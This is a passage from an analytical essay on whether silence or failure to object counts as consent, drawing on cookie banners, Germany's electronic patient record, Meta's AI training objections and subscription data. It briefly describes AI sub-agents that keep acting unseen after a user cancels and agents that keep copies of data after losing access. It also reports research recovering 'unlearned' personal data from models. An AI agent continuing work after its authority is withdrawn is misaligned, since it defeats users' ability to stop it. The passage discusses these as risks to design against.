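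| No accept button on the first screen (Farronato and colleagues) | Accepting all: 61% → about 18% | Banners in a week of ordinary browsing |

The people who closed the banner matter most for the argument about silence. On most American websites, closing it means accepting, but 52.2% of participants thought it meant rejecting. Farronato and colleagues used these beliefs to estimate that, during ordinary browsing, about 62% of people meant to accept and 30% meant to reject. Only 14% had clicked "reject all" on the neutral banner, so about half of the refusals didn't show up in the clicks even when the design was neutral.

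In the same study, a clear majority accepted tracking on a neutral banner, which suggests that manipulative design is not the only reason people accept it. The sample may have been unusually relaxed about privacy, since everyone in it had agreed to let researchers record their browsing. But a later version of *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) describes follow-up surveys in which a separate American sample and a European one gave similar answers about privacy.

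*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (published in a journal in 2021 and online again in 2025) is further evidence that manipulative design doesn't fully explain why people consent. Participants reviewed news websites, supposedly for their visual design. Most agreed to cookies whether or not the banner steered them that way, but designs that steered them toward privacy did change their choices. People have probably learned from years of banners to click "accept", so steering them toward it changes few decisions.

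Cookie banners that make refusal hard remain common. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) crawled about 97,000 websites popular in Europe and found that 56.7% of the cookie notices had no option to refuse. That figure does not cover whether sites obey a refusal.

A cookie banner puts the question on the screen, whereas people have to look for an AI training switch or Meta's objection form. If one extra screen can remove two-thirds of refusals, one would expect a low objection rate even from a public with serious reservations. The comparison has limits, because a person objects to Meta once, whereas participants in the American experiment visited about 53 websites a week. People may take more trouble over a single decision about their family photographs than over one of many cookie banners.

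### When refusing costs money

Some European websites ask visitors to choose between accepting tracking and paying for a subscription, an arrangement known as "pay or consent". Visitors must click something, so the arrangement relies on price rather than inertia. In a 2023 complaint against Meta, noyb quoted the head of contentpass, a German company that runs such subscriptions, as saying that 99.9% of visitors agree to tracking when the alternative is a €1.99 fee. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but there is little serious doubt that the great majority click "accept".

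Stated wishes look very different. According to GDPR Local's *Cookie Banner Reform Where the EU Digital Omnibus Debate Stands*, noyb puts the share of users who actively want tracking at 3% to 10%. In the focus groups behind *I will never pay for this* (2025), several participants said they would never pay, and people expected to be able to refuse cookies without losing anything. We can't tell from focus groups how common these views are, but they do show that someone can click "accept" and resent it.

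The 3% to 10% also seems to conflict with the 61% who accepted cookies on a neutral banner, partly because "cookies" covers several things. Among the few participants in the American experiment who chose between categories, 83% allowed cookies that remember preferences or make a site work, and 7% allowed those that select and deliver advertising. Many people who click "accept all" may want the working cookies and only tolerate the advertising ones. Similarly, a visitor who accepts tracking at a paywall preferred it to paying that price or leaving, but might have refused it if refusal were free.

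### Banners or a signal

The European Commission's proposed Article 88b would avoid much of this by letting people set their preference once and having their software send it to every website automatically. Farronato and colleagues estimated that a browser-level choice would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than the best possible banner, mainly because it saves time.

The member states have so far resisted. In June 2026 noyb accused Google and some governments of trying to keep the banners. Cornelißen reported that the position the Council agreed in October does not require browsers to send such a signal. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reported that it would instead make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and would exempt some advertising cookies from consent, including those that measure ads chosen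 to match a page's content. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, summed up the governments' wish as fewer banners, but not too few.

Parliament has yet to take a position and may still support the signal. Under the Council's version, a website could show the same question three times a year to a person who refuses, so the design of its banner would still affect the answer.

### Germany's electronic patient record

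Germany has tried both defaults on nearly the same population. From January 2021, public health insurers had to offer members an electronic patient record, which lets doctors see information such as test results and medication lists. Members had to apply for it. Since January 2025, insurers have created a record for every member who does not object.

| | People had to apply | People have to object |
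|---|---|---|
| Result | About 0.7% of the population had a record in early 2023 | 7% to 9% said they had objected or deleted it |
| If inaction showed what people want | More than 99% did not want a record | More than 90% want one |
| Other evidence | 18% said in 2022 that they would not use one | 71% do not actively manage theirs |

People's wishes cannot have changed that much in two years. The 0.7% and the 18% both come from Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Impulse für ein Kommunikationskonzept zum ePA-Opt-out-Verfahren* (2023), which also helps explain why so few people applied. The head of one large insurer complained that the several stages of consent made signing up needlessly hard. In a 2022 survey of 1,871 internet users, 47% wanted a doctor to fill the record for them, 21% wanted their insurer to do it, and only 6% preferred to fill an empty one themselves. Many of the people without a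 record would apparently have accepted one if somebody else did the work.

The low objection rate is no better as a measure of what people want. *Elektronische Patientenakte* (2026), a survey by the polling firm forsa for Germany's main consumer federation, vzbv, covered 1,000 publicly insured people who had heard of the record. In November 2025, 71% of them were not actively managing theirs, and 75% of that group said this was because they had not yet looked into it. That is about 53% of everyone interviewed, far more than the 9% who had objected or deleted their record.

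Some of those who stayed had the same worries as those who left. Among those who did not manage their record, 13% gave data security as a reason, or about 9% of the whole sample. So roughly as many people kept a record they worried about as got rid of one.

The federal data protection commissioner's survey of about 1,500 insured people, reported in heise online's *Survey by Data Protection Officers*, shows how easily official statistics can count inaction as approval. Seven percent had objected and another 5% still wanted to, as we would expect if people put off objecting. At least 11% said they had never received their insurer's letter about the record, yet the commissioner calculated that 85% wanted to keep their record.

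That number seems to include everyone who planned to do nothing. Among respondents who had not objected, 42% intended to use the record in the next six months and half intended to take no further action. Together they make up 92% of that group, or about 85% of the whole sample. But 43% of respondents wrongly believed that a record exists only after a person registers and installs an app. Someone who believed that would expect to have no record if they did nothing.

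Several things besides the default differed between these figures. The 2023 figure is a share of the whole population, while the later surveys cover publicly insured people and, in forsa's case, only those who knew about the record. Awareness had reached about 95% by then, after a national information campaign and heavy press coverage. The product had also changed from an app that members had to set up and fill to a record that doctors are supposed to fill for them. A better product would persuade some people who had turned down the old one.

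People's accounts of their own behavior are also unreliable. Twelve percent told the commissioner's pollsters that they actively used the record, but only about 4 million people, roughly 5% of the publicly insured, had the digital ID needed to use it. Some who said they had objected may be mistaken too, and some who said nothing may not know they have a record.

These problems make it impossible to say how much of the change came from the default alone. Even so, neither figure is a sound measure of preference. Better information and a better product could explain why more people want a record, but not why 53% of those who know about it either have one without having looked into it or were counted as having one without knowing whether they do.

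## Does withdrawal work when someone tries it?

People who get past the default and try to withdraw can reasonably expect something to change, but four things have to go right first. The person has to find the control and then complete the required steps. The organization has to carry out the withdrawal and then tell everyone who received the data or the authority. A person knows if she couldn't find the control or gave up halfway through a form, but she has almost no way to check whether the organization stopped or told the other recipients to stop.

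### An audit of cookie consent

The best evidence on all four steps comes from research on cookie consent. In *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (2025), Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues worked with a legal scholar to derive six requirements for revoking consent from the GDPR, from the EU's separate law on cookies and from regulators' guidance. Between March and June 2024 they visited the 200 most popular sites on a standard ranking from inside the EU, and 158 loaded. They accepted all cookies wherever a banner let them, looked for a way to revoke consent, used it if they found one, and recorded the cookies in the browser at each stage. For comparison, they then wiped the browser and rejected cookies instead.

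The researchers also examined 281 sites to see what happened out of users' view. These sites, some from further down the ranking, use common consent software, which stores people's choices in a readable format.

| What the law requires | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| A recognizable way to revoke | 9 of 158 sites had none |
| Revoking in the same interface as consenting | 32 of 158 sent people elsewhere |
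| No more effort than consenting took | 35 of 158 put the control inside a policy page, two or more steps away |
| Stopping the use and deleting the data | 69 of 120 still had advertising or analytics cookies in the browser |
| Recording the revocation correctly | 22 of 136 sites using the advertising industry's format still recorded a yes, as did 22 of 152 using software from the company OneTrust |
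| Telling third parties that had received the yes | 101 of 136 left at least one uninformed |

Five of the nine sites with no control set no advertising or analytics cookies, so their visitors probably had nothing to revoke. Of the 32 that sent people elsewhere, most told them to clear cookies in their browser settings or visit other companies' opt-out pages. Three asked for an email or other message. Tumblr told visitors to log in, so a person without an account might have had to hand over more data to withdraw.

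The remaining 82 sites, about half, passed on ease of use. The test was lenient, since it allowed one extra step to reach the control when accepting took none. Only 36 of the 158 sites passed on both the interface and the cookies.

On most sites, a browser that had accepted cookies and then revoked consent held more advertising cookies than one that had rejected them from the start. The software that sorted the cookies can mistake a necessary one for an advertising one, but it sorted both sets, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference. A leftover cookie doesn't prove that anyone still reads it, however.

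The figure for third parties is less certain. Kancherla and colleagues monitored traffic between the browser and other companies, so they would have missed a site that notified advertisers from its own server. Regulators have also never specified how a site should pass on a revocation. Still, in the observed traffic, 45 of the 101 sites notified none of the third parties that had received the original consent, and on 68 of the 101, third parties that had not been notified kept setting cookies.

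Much of this looks like neglect. Three sites, cisco.com, webex.com and opendns.com, added a purpose to the consent on record when it was revoked, which is hard to explain as a business strategy. Among sites with recognized consent software, 77% offered an easy way to revoke, compared with 30% of sites without it. When the researchers wrote to 23 companies about their findings, three acknowledged the email and showed interest in improving, six sent automated replies and 14 did not answer. Some sites may have fixed their controls since 2024.

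### Why a trained model is harder

A website can delete a cookie, but a trained model has no file containing the photo captions of the woman in Lyon. Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, in response to each text, so each weight reflects a vast number of texts. If Meta later deletes her captions from its dataset, the weights don't change.

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, call this the "temporality problem". A person can consent at a particular moment but can't fully withdraw that consent later. Further training may carry the influence of her data into new versions of the model. Companies that build on someone else's model often have no access to the original data, so they can't even check whether hers was included.

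The sure remedy is to train a new model from scratch without the data, which costs far too much to do for each request. Researchers have therefore developed machine unlearning, which alters an existing model instead. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should have a strict meaning. Call the full training data D and the part to remove F. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and the definition compares the whole range of models that each procedure could produce:

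- **Exact unlearning** gives the same probability distribution over models as training from scratch on D without F.
- **Approximate unlearning** allows a gap between the two distributions, up to a stated tolerance.

Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models. Yoon and colleagues complain that much of what researchers call unlearning doesn't even aim for approximate unlearning. These methods either train a model to refuse certain questions or filter its answers, and researchers then count how often it still gives a forbidden answer. Blanket refusal can score better on this measure than real removal, because a model that had never seen the posts from Lyon would still know French slang from other people's posts and might guess some answers about her correctly.

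*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* tested the difference on personal data. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, social insurance number and postcode, and trained a model to memorize them. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of the records. After one method, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But when the researchers restricted its output to letters and digits and took the *least* likely character at each position, they recovered up to 97% of the postcodes.

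The trick works because these methods push the right answer to the bottom of the model's list. If they had erased a postcode from the model, the correct digit would be no more likely to come last than any other.

Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. Companies often compress models before release by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantization. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), unlearning may change each weight by about a millionth, while the steps in a common 4-bit format are hundreds of times larger, so rounding can erase the change. The paper cites a 2025 finding that 4-bit compression brought back up to 83% of the removed knowledge. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that models could pass a deletion audit at full precision and regain the content at 4 bits, though not at 8. None of the seven methods combined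 strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression.

This weakness may be fixable. *KUDA* (2026), a newer method, largely preserved the forgetting at both levels of compression, though the model's general performance dropped somewhat at 4 bits. Hu and colleagues also found that compression brought back very little of the personal data they had invented.

Even when unlearning survives compression, the model may still hold the knowledge. In *Representational Inertia* (2026), copying internal activity from the original model into an unlearned one restored the lost answers. Those answers may have come from the original model, as the paper concedes, but a further test that used only the unlearned model still recovered part of the loss.

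How much this matters to a person depends on what the model learned about her. Hu and colleagues deliberately made their model memorize its records, and they had full access to its weights, which a chatbot's users don't have. A few captions among billions of posts may leave nothing that anyone could extract. A phone number that appears on dozens of public pages is more worrying, particularly if people can download the model, because the company can't recall the copies.

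### What an objection to Meta covers

Meta's 2025 European rollout shows where these limits lie in practice. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) answers users' questions about the objection forms. Meta does fairly well on the first two steps. Users don't have to give a reason, and a confirmed objection from 2024, before Meta paused its earlier plans, still counts. One objection covers all of a user's linked accounts, but she has to object separately for each unlinked one.

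An objection applies only to future training. Meta began training on May 27, 2025, so if the woman in Lyon had objected that August, any use it had made of her posts by then would have stood. The Hamburg data protection authority states that nobody can reverse such use with current technology. Her objection should keep all her posts, even a photograph from 2015, out of the next training run, but it can't remove any post, however recent, from a model already trained on it.

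Her objection also covers only what she published herself. If her sister posts a picture of her, Meta may train on it unless the sister objects too. She can ask her sister to do that, or to delete the picture. Meta offered no way to object to the use of her conversations with its chatbot. People with no Meta account had a separate form for information about them from elsewhere, which required supporting documents and more details than the form for account holders.

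Researchers could test cookie consent because cookies sit in the visitor's own browser, but they would need access to Meta's training records to check whether it leaves out the posts of people who objected.

### A signal for websites

Because removal is so difficult, it makes sense to keep data out before training starts. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a new signal that website operators could use to say that nobody should train AI on their content. Operators would add a few lines to robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors may collect. Currently, they have to list every company's crawler by name and keep the list up to date.

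Honoring the signal is voluntary. It expresses a preference, and the proposal is one engineer's draft with no formal standing at the body that sets internet standards (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). The four companies have committed to support it by 2027, which may make it a standard in practice. Most of the largest American and European developers have also promised to respect machine-readable preferences under a voluntary EU code of practice. The signal covers only training. A site can't use it to opt out of search, and disputes continue over how to define other uses, such as an AI system reading a page to answer a question.

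The robots.txt opt-out is also available only to whoever runs the website. The woman in Lyon could use it on her own blog, but she can't change Instagram's robots.txt.

### Agents that keep going

The subscriber with the AI agent faces a different problem, because the task he wants to stop may be spread across several places. Suppose he asks his agent to arrange a work trip. It gives the hotel search to a second agent, schedules an email to a colleague for eight the next morning and puts a hold on a room. At midnight he changes his mind, cancels the task and disconnects his accounts.

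Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why none of the confirmations he then sees would settle the matter.

| What he sees | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The task shows as canceled | A service accepted his request to cancel | Work already under way, or passed to others, continues |
| The agent has shut down | One program has stopped | Scheduled messages and jobs run on other companies' computers |
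| The account is disconnected | The service no longer accepts that credential | Credentials derived from it, and jobs the service had already accepted, remain live |

Two widely used protocols for connecting agents treat cancellation as a request, partly because a remote job may already be too far along to stop. So even after someone cancels, the email could still go out at eight, and the hotel could still turn the hold into a booking.

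The second agent may also keep working. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sub-agents that keep running, unseen and unsupervised, after the agent that launched them has stopped. It recommends passing stop signals down to sub-agents and rechecking permission before every sensitive action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that an agent can keep a stored copy of a document after losing access to the original, and that an agent unsure whether an action succeeded may repeat it.

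Stopping every agent connected with the task would go too far if other people rely on the same agents. Suppose the hotel agent also works for the subscriber's colleague. Shutting it down would cancel her trip too, while leaving it alone might let it finish the subscriber's booking. *VERA* (2026) proposes that when someone withdraws a delegation, only agents with no other valid chain of permission lose their authority, so the hotel agent would keep running, but only for the colleague.

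That rule determines which agents may continue, but it doesn't cover the messages and bookings they had already started. Zhu and Wang designed a procedure for those. It first stops anyone from issuing new permissions under the old authority. Each outside service then blocks further actions that depend on that authority and accounts for what it had already accepted. If a service can't supply that evidence, the result is "indeterminate". The procedure never treats a lack of response as success.

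In their tests, canceling alone didn't stop an action that was already scheduled, but a block at the outside service did. Those tests used no real outside services, so they don't show how often commercial agents carry on after a user disconnects them. Nobody seems to have measured that the way researchers have measured cookies.

Even a stop that works perfectly can't unsend an email or delete the subscriber's address from a hotel's records. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends its user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address. If the user withdraws consent partway through, other agents may act as though he hadn't, and companies that received his data may already have stored it.

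### When nobody notices the failure

It matters whether people can find out about such limits. A Meta user who reads the Hamburg guidance knows that a late objection won't apply retroactively, so she can object early or post less. But when revoking cookie consent fails, the visitor still sees the switch move to "off". She has no reason to complain to a regulator or avoid the site, and the site gets no complaint that might prompt a repair.

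In practice, her right is weaker than the right as written, however many people use it. If every visitor to those 101 sites had revoked consent, the exercise rate would have been 100%, but at least one company on each site could still have acted on the original consent alone, unless it learned of the revocation from the site some other way. A right that few people use but that works every time gives each person who uses it more control.

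Silent failures also make the exercise rate look lower than it is. Kancherla and colleagues point out that an advertising company that never hears of a revocation can show a regulator the earlier yes as proof of consent. The company's files don't distinguish people who withdrew from people who never tried, so any count based on those files will treat both groups as still consenting.

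## Does not objecting tell us what people want?

Even with perfect records, we couldn't tell how many of the users who never objected are content and how many would rather withdraw. Simple algebra shows what else we would need to know.

### One rate, two unknowns

Let *u* be the share of users who want out of an arrangement. Let *s*, the response probability, be the chance that a person who wants out acts on it. If nobody objects by mistake, the share of users who object, *r*, is:

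r = u × s

The company can observe only *r*. Suppose 1.3% of a platform's users object. It could be that 66% want out and 2% of those act, in which case the company is using the data of an unwilling majority. It could also be that 2% want out and 65% of those act, in which case nearly everyone is content. (These values of *s* are illustrative.) By itself, the objection rate shows only that at least 1.3% of users want out.

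Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a particular silent person wants out:

P(wants out | silent) = u(1 − s) / [u(1 − s) + (1 − u)]

The numerator is the share of users who want out but stay silent, and the denominator is the share who stay silent for any reason. Suppose 660 of 1,000 users want out. If *s*, the share of those users who object, is 2%, then 13 object, leaving 647 unwilling users and 340 content ones silent. About 65.5% of the silent users want out, almost the same as the 66% of all users who wanted out to begin with. If *s* is 90%, 594 object, leaving 66 unwilling users and 340 content ones silent, so the figure drops to about 16%.

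| Illustrative value of *s* | Share of all users who object | Share of silent users who want out |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% | 65.5% |
| 25% | 16.5% | 59% |
| 50% | 33% | 49% |
| 90% | 59% | 16% |

All four rows assume that 66% of users want out. Even when half of them object, about half of the users who stay silent still want out.

The formula estimates how many unwilling users stay silent, but it treats everyone who wants out alike and doesn't measure how much they mind. People who mind a lot are more likely to act than people who mind a little, so the unwilling users who stay silent probably mind less on average.

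### What German Meta users said

One way to estimate *u* is to ask people. In June 2025, shortly after Meta began training on Europeans' posts, the Gallup Institute surveyed 1,000 Meta users in Germany on behalf of noyb (2025). Only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training, 66% did not, and 27% did not care. About 40% remembered Meta's notice, including 21% of people aged 16 to 30 and 48% of those over 60.

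The survey's sponsor, noyb, had a lot at stake. It had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action, in which it calculated that €500 per user would come to about €137 billion. Whether Meta may rely on legitimate interests depends partly on what its users reasonably expect, so noyb could use the results in a legal case. Its headline gives only the 7%, so readers may count the indifferent among the opposed. noyb also extrapolated from the 27% of respondents who had never heard of Meta's plans to 68 million people across the EU, although Gallup had interviewed only Germans.

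None of this makes the 66% wrong, but the wording may have raised it. People seldom *want* a company to use their data, even if they would tolerate it in return for a free service. The phrase "personal data" may also have made some respondents think of private messages, which Meta had said it would not use. But respondents with no strong view could say they didn't care, and two-thirds still said no.

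Not filling in the form is a sign of weak feelings only in people who knew the form existed. This limits a more general objection, that surveys exaggerate how much people care because saying no to a pollster takes no effort, whereas filling in a form takes a few minutes.

The survey gives a rough estimate of *s*. If only people who remembered Meta's notice could object, and all of them who wanted out did so, *s* would be 40%. In that case, 54% of silent users would want out, compared with 66% of all users. Some people heard about the plans elsewhere, bringing the total who knew to 73%. If everyone in that larger group who wanted out had objected, 34% of silent users would want out. Both calculations favor Meta because they assume that nobody who knew and wanted out put off objecting or gave up. They also assume that people who wanted out were as likely as others to know about the plans.

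Suppose we distrust the survey and assume that four out of five people who said no don't really mind. That leaves about 13% who want out. An objection rate of 1.3% would mean that one in ten of them had acted, and about 12% of the silent users would still want out. Most users would now be content, but we would conclude this almost entirely because we discounted the survey. Knowing that a user stayed silent would only lower the chance that they want out from about 13% to 12%.

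### When a payment card expires

Researchers can also estimate *s* from behavior, by finding a moment when an arrangement stops continuing by default. For a subscription, this happens when the customer replaces an expired or missing payment card. The subscription had been renewing automatically, but now it usually lapses unless she gives the service her new card details.

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used records from a large American card network to follow subscribers to ten popular services, including entertainment and newspapers. The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month around the time a subscriber's card was replaced. People are unlikely to tire of a service just when their card is replaced, so many of those who left had probably stopped wanting the subscription earlier.

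Einav and colleagues fitted two models to these patterns. In one, subscribers think about the subscription only in some months, and cancel if it is no longer worth the price. In this model, they paid attention in 18% of months on average, ranging from under 5% to 50% across services. That is close to a measurement of *s*, the monthly chance that a person who would rather cancel does so. In the other model, subscribers always pay attention but find canceling a nuisance. Both fit the data well. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the more important cause, though they call the evidence circumstantial. In either model, inertia roughly doubled the services' revenue on average. For one service, the attention model implies that subscriptions lasted 14.2 months, while fully attentive customers would have kept them for 3.9.

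However, replacing a card reverses the default, so some people lose a subscription they would have kept if they had got around to entering the new number. About 20% of those who left for at least two months came back during the 25 months of the study. The number of subscriptions lost around card replacement therefore overstates how many people wanted to leave.

The monthly figure also shows that *s* depends on how long one waits. If people who had stopped wanting a service had an independent 18% chance of canceling each month, 91% of them would be gone within a year. The same calculation for the service that subscribers noticed least gives only about 42%. Both numbers are likely to be too high, because someone who forgot in March will probably forget in April too. Still, for a typical service, a year without canceling is reasonable evidence that the subscriber wants it.

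Assuming the same about data or AI agents would be risky. A subscription appears on a bank statement every month with its price. The woman in Lyon gets no such reminder, and an AI agent's continued access to a mailbox never appears on a bill if the agent is part of a plan its owner keeps for other reasons.

### Refused treatments

Appeals are another way to see what inaction can hide, because someone rules on whether the person had a good case. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people in Medicare, the American public health program mainly for those aged 65 and over. Doctors must ask the insurer to approve many treatments in advance. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of these requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF.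 Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

The 88.5% of patients who didn't appeal presumably still wanted the treatment, since their doctors had just requested it. If 80.7% of the refusals that nobody appealed would also have been overturned on appeal, about 2.9 million of them were mistakes.

That estimate is almost certainly far too high, because people choose which refusals to appeal. A doctor with a strong case and a very sick patient is more likely to appeal than one who suspects the insurer is right. KFF also notes that some requests may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In those cases the appeal succeeds even though the insurer's first decision was reasonable given the information it had.

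The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services avoided the problem in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) by sampling refusals whether or not anyone had appealed them. Coding experts and physicians reviewed 247 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and estimated that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. More than 80% of appeals succeeded that year too, so judging all refusals by the appealed ones would have overestimated the share of mistaken refusals about sixfold.

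The same review gives a rough value for *s*. Within three months, insurers had reversed wrongful refusals amounting to 3% of all refusals, mostly because someone appealed. So they had corrected fewer than a quarter of the wrongful refusals (3 out of 13). In this sample, insurers reversed every wrongful refusal that anyone appealed, so the patients who went without approval were those for whom nobody had appealed.

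Out of 100 refusals, 13 were wrong and 3 of those were corrected, which leaves 10 wrongful refusals among the 97 still standing. A refusal that was still standing therefore had about a 10% chance of being wrong, compared with 13% for all refusals. These percentages are approximate because the sample was small, but they are based on measured values, whereas the Meta example had to use invented ones.

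Inaction gave some information here. Patients and doctors appealed only 7.5% of all refusals in 2019, but probably closer to a fifth of the wrongful ones. People with good cases appeal more often, but not often enough for the lack of an appeal to show that a refusal was right.

More recent figures have the same limitation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the non-urgent refusals that people appealed in 2025. That doesn't necessarily mean appeals became less successful after 2024, because the later figure covers only the largest insurers, leaves out urgent requests and is based on percentages that insurers published, often without the number of appeals.

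The success rate of appeals also varies with the treatment. PALTmed (2026), an American medical association for long-term care, summarized an inspector general's review of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. In June 2024, patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and insurers reversed 95% of those. The lack of an appeal is weak evidence that the other 82% were justified. But we can't assume that 95% of them were wrong either, and only a random sample of the unappealed refusals could show how many were.

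### Asking research participants again

People who stay silent are sometimes content. In 2010, Ludman and colleagues reported on an American study of aging and dementia whose participants had given DNA samples. The researchers later asked them for permission to put their genetic data, without names, into a national database for other scientists to use. *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* (Cote, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) reports that 1,159 of the 1,340 eligible participants, or 86%, agreed. Among those who answered, 11.6% refused.

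If the researchers had instead announced the plan, invited objections and heard none, they would have been right about what nearly nine in ten participants wanted. That would have been true even if *s* had been zero, because so few people wanted to be left out. But many participants wouldn't have liked the procedure. Among those who had agreed to share their data and then answered questions about the process, 69% thought it very important that the researchers had asked, and 40% considered an opt-out unacceptable.

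Cote and colleagues tried the same thing with 1,833 people who had taken part in three lung cancer studies, some of them ten years earlier. They sent each person a form with a prepaid envelope and telephoned those who didn't reply.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Returned the form and agreed | 42.3% |
| Researchers could not find them | 37.0% |
| Promised to return the form but never did | 13.7% |
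| Refused | 5.3% |
| Too ill to answer | 1.6% |

In this case, data stayed out of the database by default. Counting every missing form as a refusal would put opposition at 58%, while counting everything short of a refusal as acceptance would put support at 95%. Among the people who gave a definite answer, 89% agreed.

The 252 people who promised to return the form show that inertia can hide agreement as well as objection. About a quarter of those who agreed in writing or on the phone never completed the paperwork. Cote and colleagues suspect that some were refusing politely, but others said they had forgotten or had accidentally thrown the form away. In nearly half of the phone records that included details of a conversation, the participant had forgotten taking part in the original study.

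These people had volunteered for medical research, and the participants in the dementia study were still in regular contact with the researchers, so we can infer little from their willingness about how Meta's users feel. But *u* can vary greatly between two uses of personal data, as it did between the dementia study, where 12% refused, and the German survey, where 66% said no, so a company can't rely on a reassuring figure from another setting.

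### When silence is good evidence

How high *s* must be for silence to count as good evidence depends on how many people wanted out to begin with. Suppose we ask for fewer than one in ten of the silent people to be unwilling. The formula then gives the minimum value of *s*:

| Share who want out | Example | *s* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Participants in the dementia study | 19% |
| 33% | Half the German figure | 77% |
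| 66% | German Meta users, taken at their word | 94% |

A popular arrangement passes this test easily, even if most people who dislike it do nothing, but an unpopular one passes only if nearly everyone who dislikes it objects, in which case the company would receive many objections. So a company can't use a low objection rate to rebut a survey showing widespread opposition unless it has separate evidence that *s* is high.

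Germany's electronic patient record comes closer to providing that evidence. In the data protection commissioner's survey, 7% had objected and another 5% still wanted to, which puts *s* at about 58% among people who had made up their minds. About 5% of those who hadn't objected wanted out, compared with 12% overall. But many members hadn't looked into the record and had no settled wish that the calculation could include.

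Probably far fewer than the 66% in the German survey would go to much trouble to keep their posts out of a model. A defender of Meta could use these estimates to argue that the survey also greatly overstates how many people want out. If 1.3% of users objected, and *s* was between the 18% a month for subscriptions and the 58% for patient records, only about 2% to 7% wanted out. The argument is serious, but the 1.3% is invented, since Meta doesn't publish its objection rate, and the values of *s* come from settings with stronger reminders. A monthly charge or a letter about one's medical file is harder to overlook than a notice that most Meta users couldn't remember.

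Knowledge and an easy form may not be enough either. If the woman in Lyon doesn't fill in the form because one account makes no difference to Meta, her reasoning is sound, and millions of others could reason the same way. *s* would then be low even though nobody was confused or prevented from objecting.

The response probability also depends on what has gone wrong. If the subscriber's agent orders the wrong groceries, he finds out when they arrive and will probably change its permissions or disconnect it within days, so his continued use is good evidence that the shopping goes well. If the agent has been copying his contacts to another company, he may never find out, and his continued use is no evidence that he accepts the copying. An unused off-switch is likewise evidence only against faults that someone would have noticed.

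The most direct solution is to examine a random sample of the silent cases, as the inspector general did. A company that believes its users are content could pick a few thousand who have never objected, briefly explain the arrangement, and ask them to choose between staying in and leaving, with neither option preselected. If nearly all of them chose to stay, that would be much better evidence of contentment than any number of unused forms. If a third chose to leave, the low objection rate would have been misleading.

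Exercise rates are more useful for comparisons over time. If the form, the notice and the publicity stay the same, *s* should stay roughly the same. If objections then tripled after a company announced a new use of data, that would suggest that about three times as many people want out. In practice, a controversial change also attracts press coverage, so more people learn about the form and *s* rises. California's August jump in deletion requests may have had little to do with any change in how many residents wanted their data deleted.

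## Does not objecting count as consent?

Suppose a company explained its arrangement to a random sample of silent users and 95% chose to stay. The company would have learned what its users want, but it would not have had their permission during the months before it asked. Di Nucci's *Consent ain't anything* compares this to elections, where most citizens' approval isn't enough to put a party in government because they also have to vote for it. Approval is a state of mind that others can only guess at, so it can't substitute for consent, which works only if others can tell that a person has given it.

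People notice the difference. In the American dementia study, many participants who agreed to share their data still called an opt-out unacceptable.

Philosophers have argued for more than three centuries about whether silence can itself be consent, and not just evidence of what someone wants. The debate has mostly been about governments, since few people have ever formally agreed to be governed.

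### A highway and a ship

Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), held that nobody can become subject to a government without his own consent. He argued that people who had never said yes consent tacitly by enjoying any part of the country's territory, whether by owning land, taking a lodging for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway". This consent is revocable, because the obligation ends when the enjoyment does. Someone who gives up his land may join another country, unless he has consented expressly, in which case he is bound permanently. Online services rely on much the same argument when they treat continued use as acceptance of new terms.

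About sixty years later, Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, made two objections. First, a man can consent by staying only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice, and people born under a government generally think they owe it allegiance by birth. Second, he must be free to leave, and a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not. Hume compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and would drown if he left, and who therefore doesn't freely accept the captain's authority by staying aboard. For Hume, the truest case of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

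The subscriber with the AI agent resembles Hume's foreigner, at least if he understood what he was connecting. The woman in Lyon is not much like the man on the ship, since she can object and keep her Instagram account. Hume's point about belief is a bigger problem for Meta, because if she never saw the notice, she can't have thought of her silence as a choice.

### Silence in a boardroom

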